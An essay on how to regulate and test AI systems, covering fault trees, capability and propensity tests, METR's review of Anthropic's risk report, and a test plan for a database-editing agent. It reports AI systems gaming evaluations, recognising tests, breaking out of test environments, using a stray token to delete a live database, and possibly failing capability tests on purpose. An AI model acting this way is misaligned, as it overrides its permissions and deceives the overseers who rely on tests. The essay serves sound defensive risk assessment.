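Many AI rules are modeled on product safety, in which a company builds a product, tests it, and then either sells it or reworks it. *Product safety is a poor model for AI governance* (Korzekwa, 2023) gives two reasons to think this approach won't work for advanced AI.

Tests of a finished system may not predict how it behaves in use. Researchers trained a simulated robot hand to grasp an object by having people judge videos of its attempts. The hand learned to move between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping. In another experiment, the researcher Charles Ofria tried to stop digital organisms from evolving to copy themselves faster. He tested each mutant separately and removed the fast ones, but the organisms evolved to recognise the test and stop copying during it.

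Korzekwa's other reason is that a capable system can do harm before anyone sells it, because it may seek influence outside its test environment. When Korzekwa wrote this in February 2023, the main examples were game-playing programs that exploited bugs. The break-in at Hugging Face has since made the argument much more convincing. A law that applies only once a product is on sale would have come too late, which is a good argument for SB 53's provisions on internal use.

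Korzekwa grants that product-safety rules could still be useful alongside other rules, especially early on, and proposes no alternative. Korzekwa also acknowledges that self-spreading malware needs no high-level decision-making. The essay therefore makes a strong case for regulating development, but it doesn't settle whether the regulator should look first for capable models or for badly isolated test environments.

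In April 2025, Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute came close to the opposite view in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, arguing that nobody can establish the safety of an AI model in general. Aviation regulators approve a particular aircraft design against requirements for that kind of aircraft, and have no test for vehicles in general. A traditional *safety case* is an argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a specific use in a specific setting. A model's score on general puzzles is very weak evidence of whether it can identify targets for an army.

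They also object to letting AI companies decide how much risk is acceptable. The nuclear engineer Chauncey Starr, who helped found modern risk analysis, thought that experts in a democracy should estimate the risks and leave society to decide which to accept. He suggested an upper limit for nuclear power of about 100 deaths a year per million people, in line with the ordinary risks of life. Company thresholds such as "severe scale" contain no comparable number, and no legislature chose them.

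Safety engineering can be much more exact. Khlaaf and Myers West describe *safety integrity levels*, which grade a protective function by how often it fails when needed. The lowest level allows failure between 1 and 10 per cent of the time, and the highest between 0.001 and 0.01 per cent. Anthropic's automated reviewer of agents' actions missed 17 per cent of a small set of real violations, and an explicit instruction not to attack failed to stop Mythos 5 in 12 per cent of AISI's replays. Both failure rates are too high for even the lowest level. The comparison is rough, because both figures come from small samples of difficult cases, but it shows that current checks on AI agents fall far short of what engineers expect in a chemical plant.

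Khlaaf and Myers West are less persuasive when they dismiss worries about autonomous AI as speculative, because agents have since attacked outside organisations without being asked. Assessing each use separately is also difficult for a general model, because customers keep finding new uses, and it works badly when an agent leaves the setting the engineers assessed. An engineer examining OpenAI's test in June 2026 would have described its use as measuring skill at attacking software inside an isolated computer. A thorough engineer might also have asked what would happen if the isolation failed, but could have answered only by considering how capable the agents were.

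### What would come first on a regulator's list

Suppose that a regulator can investigate only a few kinds of system next year.

| | Ranking by capability | Ranking by missing or weak checks |
|---|---|---|
| First on the list | Unreleased models inside the leading laboratories, then the strongest models on sale | Weapons, automated decisions about benefits or arrest, and agents that can delete data or move money unreviewed |
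| Likely to be overlooked | Simple programs with wide permissions, and decades-old statistical scores that affect people's lives | Capable models whose official permissions look harmless, and skilled help for a user who wants to do harm |

A regulator that ranked AI systems by capability would have inspected OpenAI before July 2026, provided it measured ability directly instead of relying on a threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> training operations. It would never have inspected Michigan's unemployment agency. A regulator that ranked systems by their lack of human checks would have put Michigan's near the top of its list, but might have put OpenAI's agents near the bottom because their permissions were modest.

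Ranking systems by human checks would also take more resources than ranking them by capability. Only a handful of companies train the most capable models, so a small expert team could visit them all. Many more organisations run badly supervised programs, often without knowing it. A regulator who ranks by checks would probably have to start with a few sectors where mistakes are hardest to reverse, and rely on the organisations themselves to report what their systems can delete, spend or decide.

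## How to test an AI system for each kind of danger

Organisations can't report what their AI systems could delete, spend or decide until someone has tested them, and researchers disagree about what to test. One option is for a developer to test the model before anyone uses it. The other is to test a deployment, meaning the model together with its tools, permissions, users and safeguards.

### Whether safety is a property of the model

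Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, argue that most safety questions can't be answered until someone specifies the setting. Their main example is phishing, in which an email persuades people to open a harmful link or attachment. The email may be an ordinary reminder about a deadline, with only the attachment being malicious. The model that writes the email never sees the attachment, so it could avoid helping with phishing only by refusing to write emails. They see the same problem with biological weapons, because most of an attacker's questions would be about ordinary laboratory work.

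They would therefore put most defences against misuse outside the model, such as in email scanners. They would also change the purpose of *red teaming*, in which testers try to make a system do harm. Any model can be misused somehow, so they would have red teams find out early what attackers will soon be able to do. They think outsiders should lead this work, because a developer that turned its own model into the best possible hacking tool might have to admit that it was selling something it could not make safe.

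Narayanan and Kapoor apply their claim that safety is not a model property mainly to misuse and say it applies less strongly to accidents. They also accept that some output, such as sexual images of children, is harmful whatever anyone does with it, so a model should refuse to produce it. Critics reply that safety is sometimes a model property. Some measures work best inside the model and others in the surrounding system, so a blanket rule against either is unhelpful.

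Agents have made this reply more convincing than it was in 2024. The phishing argument depends on the model knowing very little about its situation, but an agent that can read a company's files and email often has enough information to see that a deletion would hurt customers. AISI's simulated attacks showed that models also differ in what they do with such information, which a test of the setting alone would miss. The original argument still holds when a person splits a harmful project into innocent-looking requests.

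### What a capability test establishes

In a capability test, researchers give a model tasks and record which ones it completes. A success is strong evidence that the model has the ability, but a failure is weaker evidence that it doesn't, because the model might have succeeded with a better prompt, more time or different tools. Capability tests are therefore good at showing the least a model can do. To show the most, testers need tasks that the model still fails after they have tried hard to help it.

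Tasks hard enough to find the limits of the most capable models are running out. In June 2026, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks to get a quick upper limit on the model's abilities. The model completed some that no public model METR had evaluated had solved, and METR could not set a limit. METR still judged that Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate leading research projects lasting several weeks. It based this judgement on the task scores and other evidence, including information from Anthropic and the model's poor choices on an open-ended research task.

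Even a perfect measure of capability would not measure risk. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes capabilities as sources of risk that turn into harm only through particular people, targets and weak defences. A regulator can't tell from a test score how many criminals will use the model or how well their targets are defended.

The best reason to test models anyway is that nobody can list all their later uses. Before releasing Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic could not have tested it with the misplaced access token that later let it delete PocketOS's database. If a developer publishes what a model can do when asked to find stray passwords, every customer can take that into account, including those with uses the developer never imagined, though each customer still has to find out where its own passwords are.

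### Fault trees and event trees

Engineers in other industries use methods such as fault trees and event trees to combine what they know about a machine with what they know about its surroundings. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* of 1975 was the first large study to use both to estimate the chance of a catastrophe.

A fault tree starts with a harm and works backwards to its causes. For example, a car-rental firm might have an AI agent that can change its live database. The harm at the top of the tree is the permanent loss of all bookings. This happens only if the agent sends a command to delete them, the reviewer fails to stop it, and the backup fails. An engineer connects these three events with an AND gate and, if they are independent, multiplies their probabilities. The agent might send the command because it misunderstood its task, or because it obeyed a malicious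 instruction hidden in a customer's message. Either cause is enough, so the two go under an OR gate.

Suppose that the chance of a disastrous misunderstanding is 8 per cent a year, and the chance that the agent obeys a malicious instruction is 2 per cent. The reviewer misses 20 per cent of such commands and the backup fails 10 per cent of the time. Then:

P(loss) = [1 − (1 − 0.08)(1 − 0.02)] × 0.20 × 0.10 ≈ 0.002

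The firm can expect to lose its bookings about once in 500 years. But if the agent's access token can also delete the backup, one mistake may destroy both copies. The factor of 0.10 then no longer applies, and the expected interval falls to about 50 years. A fault tree would have exposed this weakness at PocketOS if the person drawing it had asked where the backups were.

An event tree starts with something going wrong and traces what could happen next. This one starts when the agent sends the command and branches at each safeguard. Suppose also that a working backup is less than an hour old 70 per cent of the time and a day old otherwise.

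| Does the reviewer stop the command? | Does the backup work? | How old is the backup? | Result | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes (80%) | Not needed | Not needed | Nothing lost | 80% |
| No (20%) | Yes (90%) | Under an hour (70%) | A few bookings lost | 12.6% |
| No (20%) | Yes (90%) | A day (30%) | A day's bookings lost | 5.4% |
| No (20%) | No (10%) | No usable copy | All bookings lost | 2% |

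The event tree distinguishes nuisances from disasters, which a simple count of harmful events cannot do. It also helps the firm decide what to spend money on. For example, hourly backups would remove most of the day-long losses but would not help in the 2 per cent of cases in which the backup fails.

### Adapting the trees to AI

A tree can include only the failures someone has thought of. Jackson and colleagues point out that nuclear and aerospace engineers can specify most of the ways their machines fail, whereas a general-purpose AI system works in open-ended settings and can make mistakes that look like correct answers. An engineer drawing a tree for OpenAI's hacking test would probably have left out the route the agents took to Hugging Face.

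Jackson and colleagues describe a 2025 framework by Anna Katariina Wisakanto and others that is meant to make such omissions less likely. Assessors work through a list of the system's features rather than starting from familiar accidents. The features fall into four groups: the system's capabilities, its knowledge of particular fields, its affordances, and the areas of life it could affect. Assessors consider what harm could follow both if the system is good at something and if it is bad at it. They trace each pathway forwards from the system and backwards from the harm. They write down their assumptions and give a risk level within a broad band rather than a single probability.

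Checking for both competence and incompetence suits this dispute, because one side worries about clever systems and the other about crude ones. The PocketOS agent showed both when it resourcefully found a token in an unrelated file and then carelessly used it to delete live data. An assessor who checked only for excessive ability, or only for unreliability, would have missed half the problem.

Risk models of this kind still have serious limits, which Jackson and colleagues collected partly from a workshop with 22 experts. Most current risk models treat the steps towards a harm as independent, although an AI system that is good at one step of a cyberattack is usually good at the others. Suppose an attack has four steps and the system has a 50 per cent chance of managing each one. The attack succeeds about 6 per cent of the time if the steps are independent, but 50 per cent of the time if one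 underlying ability determines all four. Modelling these connections quickly becomes laborious, since ten quantities have 45 possible pairings.

The estimates also tend to be too low, because they include only the scenarios someone chose to model. They can still help a company decide which safeguard to buy first, but they are a poor basis for declaring a system safe. No one can check forecasts of AI catastrophes against past ones, the way insurers check flood models against past floods. Some researchers have begun using language models in place of scarce human experts, so AI systems are being asked to estimate the danger of systems much like themselves.

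Jackson and colleagues recommend building several risk models with different assumptions and comparing them. If two models both show that a reviewer would prevent more damage than a better backup, assessors can decide what to do first even when the models' estimates of the expected damage differ widely. Jackson and colleagues also want assessors to keep a list of their assumptions and revisit it when something important changes, such as the release of a more capable AI model, instead of waiting for an annual review.

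### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) shows how much a risk assessment can depend on a single assumption. In one part, the company defends eight claims about the risk that its models might act against people's intentions. Some concern what the models can do, such as the claim that they are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. Others concern what the models tend to do, such as the claim that severe misalignment throughout a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. Anthropic also argues that its safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe in most of the cases it considers. It is least confident about a model with hidden, pervasive misalignment, where it calls prevention only "somewhat likely".

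In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR's Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave their best guess that the risk of catastrophe was indeed low as of July 2026, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic kept out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

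The review was fairly brief, and Jurkovic and colleagues relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they could not tell what the company might have left out. Anthropic also had the right to veto publication. It removed nothing, and the reviewers say its comments did not change their conclusions. Those conclusions are not flattering, so the veto probably did little to soften them.

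An assurance based on a model's limited capability becomes less reliable as capability grows. METR measures a model's *time horizon*, the length of task the model completes half the time, based on how long the task takes a skilled human. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that time horizons on mostly software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate they grow tenfold in a year. Limited capability, the main reason for thinking Anthropic's models were safe in July 2026, might therefore no longer apply by July 2027, even if the company's safeguards were just as good and its models behaved no worse.

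It may also be hard to tell when the assurance no longer holds. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covered the danger that AI might speed up AI research too much. METR agreed that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in, writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that there are no settled ways to measure whether AI systems might try to undermine human control, and that it is hard to put a confident limit on the risk even a few months ahead. A good score on an alignment test may mean only that training taught the model to do well on such tests.

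METR, an outside reviewer, had more confidence in the limits of what one leading AI company's models could do at the time than in the checks on them. This is a reason to assess capability, but not capability alone, because the company will need checks that work by the time its models outgrow those limits.

### Questions to ask about a deployment

A tester also needs to know how critical the setting is, what access the system has, and what permissions it has. The *International AI Safety Report* considers these three features of a deployment, and Stix and colleagues turn a similar list into questions that an official or manager can ask.

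For the setting, they ask how serious a failure would be and how far it could spread. If rental desks at several airports depend on the rental firm's database, one bad command could strand thousands of travellers, though it wouldn't threaten a nation. For each affordance, they ask whether the task requires it and what else the system could do with it. An agent that corrects misspelt names may need a connection to the database, but perhaps it could work on a copy and send its corrections to an engineer. For permissions, they apply the principle of least privilege and ask whether the benefit of less human oversight is worth the added risk.

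An organisation can start with these questions before anyone settles which capabilities are dangerous, but the answers can be wrong. If everyone has forgotten an access token in an old file, a manager may sincerely report that an agent can't reach the live data, so somebody has to test whether it can.

### A test plan for an agent with database access

Suppose the rental firm wants its agent to correct bookings in the live database and expects it to take a million actions a year. Staff will approve the risky ones. The firm could run five tests before switching the agent on.

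The first test measures *capability*. Engineers give the agent a copy of the database, hide some spare passwords on the test computer, and tell it to delete everything, gain permissions it doesn't have and alter its own logs. They help it as much as they can. If the agent gains new permissions, the firm can't rely on a list of those it granted.

The copy has to be properly isolated, and the engineers should check this themselves. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 records for supposedly offline tests from which Claude had entered outsiders' systems, and found only three of the four cases. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the search missed a group of tests that also had internet access. The company later scanned about 481 million records and found no other cases as serious. Engineers can check for internet access in a minute by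 trying to open a website from the test computer, but the firm should also check less obvious routes, such as services for installing software.

The engineers next test the agent's *propensity* to exceed its authority. They give it 300 ordinary jobs, many with an obstacle such as a failed login or an instruction that it can't follow by permitted means, and record how often it exceeds its authority and how it does so. METR (2026), in a progress report from June, rates incidents on separate scales for how far an agent knowingly went beyond the user's intended limits and how deceptive it was. Deception matters because an agent that restores the wrong booking and reports it is easier to manage than one that hides the mistake.

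For comparison, the firm should also give some of the same jobs to its human engineers, or to the script it uses now. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend judging an AI model's *marginal risk*, the risk it adds beyond what people can already do without it. If engineers delete the wrong table twice a year, an agent that does so once a year while doing the same work may be an improvement.

The third test is an *inventory of permissions*. An engineer logs in with the agent's credentials, on a copy configured like the live system, and tries every command that could delete, overwrite, send or pay for something. Trying them is necessary because a token's name doesn't reliably show what it allows, as PocketOS found. For each command that works, the engineer follows Leveson's approach to safety and considers what would happen if the agent sent it by mistake, sent it at the wrong moment, stopped halfway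 or failed to send it. The firm then withdraws every permission the job doesn't require.

Fourth, the firm tests its *reviewers* by planting errors among the real requests they see. It should spread 50 errors over several weeks, since people search more carefully when errors are common. If reviewers approve a planted error, the firm should intercept it before it reaches the live data. It should also count how many harmless requests the reviewers refuse. The firm should repeat the test because people can lose skills they no longer practise. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which clinicians' ability to detect tumours without AI had dropped by 6 per cent three months after their clinics introduced it.

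The last test is a *recovery drill*. Without warning, a manager tells the staff to assume that the database is gone and asks them to rebuild it on an empty server, using nothing that the agent's credentials could have deleted. The firm measures how long this takes and how many recent bookings are missing. A drill would have shown PocketOS, before it lost its data, how old its newest separate copy was. It also protects the firm from human mistakes, like the one behind the lost edit of the Swedish television series.

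### What the results allow the firm to conclude

Suppose that the agent completes all 300 jobs without exceeding its authority. If its true failure rate is *p* and the jobs are independent, the chance of such a perfect result is (1 − *p*)<sup>300</sup>. This chance falls to 5 per cent when *p* is about 1 per cent:

(1 − 0.01)<sup>300</sup> ≈ 0.05

The firm can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is no higher than about 1 per cent, which still allows up to 10,000 failures in a million actions. Dividing three by the number of perfect trials gives a quick estimate of this upper limit. To show that the agent will fail no more than ten times in a million actions, the firm would need about 300,000 perfect trials.

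The range of plausible rates is also wide when a model does misbehave. Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of AISI's 43 runs, or 21 per cent. The true rate under those conditions could plausibly be from about 10 to 36 per cent.

Suppose the reviewers catch 45 of the 50 planted errors. Their measured catch rate is 90 per cent, but with so few errors, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 78 to 97 per cent. If the agent fails 10,000 times a year, the reviewers might let through anywhere from 300 to 2,200 failures. Planting 500 errors would narrow the interval to about three points on either side of 90 per cent, but the test would take the reviewers ten times as long unless the firm made errors more common, which would make it less realistic.

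| Test | Result | What it is consistent with |
|---|---|---|
| Propensity | No failures in 300 jobs | A failure rate of up to about 1%, or 10,000 in a million actions |
| Reviewers | 45 of 50 planted errors caught | A catch rate between about 78% and 97% |
| Recovery drill | 10 successful drills out of 10 | A success rate as low as about 74% |

Few firms will run ten full drills, let alone 300,000 trials. The firm would do better to change the database so the agent's account cannot delete bookings. The engineer can then test each type of delete command directly, because a correctly configured database refuses the same command from the same account every time.

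### When the agent knows it is a test

All these calculations assume that the agent behaves in the test as it will in real use. Bengio and colleagues report that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in the tests. In its risk report, Anthropic lists as a limitation that its models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

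Suppose the firm's agent recognises 270 of the 300 jobs as tests and behaves perfectly in those. Only the other 30 show what it does when it believes its actions are real. Even with no failures in those 30, its failure rate could be as high as about 10 per cent, or nearly 100,000 failures in a million actions. If the agent recognises all 300, the tests don't show how it behaves at work, and running 300,000 more would not help. The firm usually can't tell how many the agent recognised, because a model's output may not reveal that it suspects a test.

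The reviewers' catch rate has a related weakness, because it covers only the kinds of error that the engineers planted. If an agent behaves well in tests but disguises harmful changes in real use, the reviewers could catch 90 per cent of the planted errors and almost none of the harmful changes.

The firm can make its tests harder for the agent to recognise by using real jobs from past months, with the original typing mistakes and half-finished notes. It can also start the agent on real work where staff can easily undo its changes, and keep counting its failures. This evidence covers only work with limited permissions. An agent that behaves well while it can only correct names might behave differently once it can issue refunds.

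The results of the permission inventory and the recovery drill don't depend on the agent's good behaviour. An agent without permission to delete a booking can't delete it, whether or not it thinks the booking is real, and it can't destroy a backup it has no access to. Both results hold only while the agent can't obtain someone else's credentials. The capability test is meant to check this, but an agent that recognises the test could deliberately fail it. The firm should therefore keep at least one copy of its bookings offline, where a password won't give access to it, and repeat the capability test whenever it changes the model.
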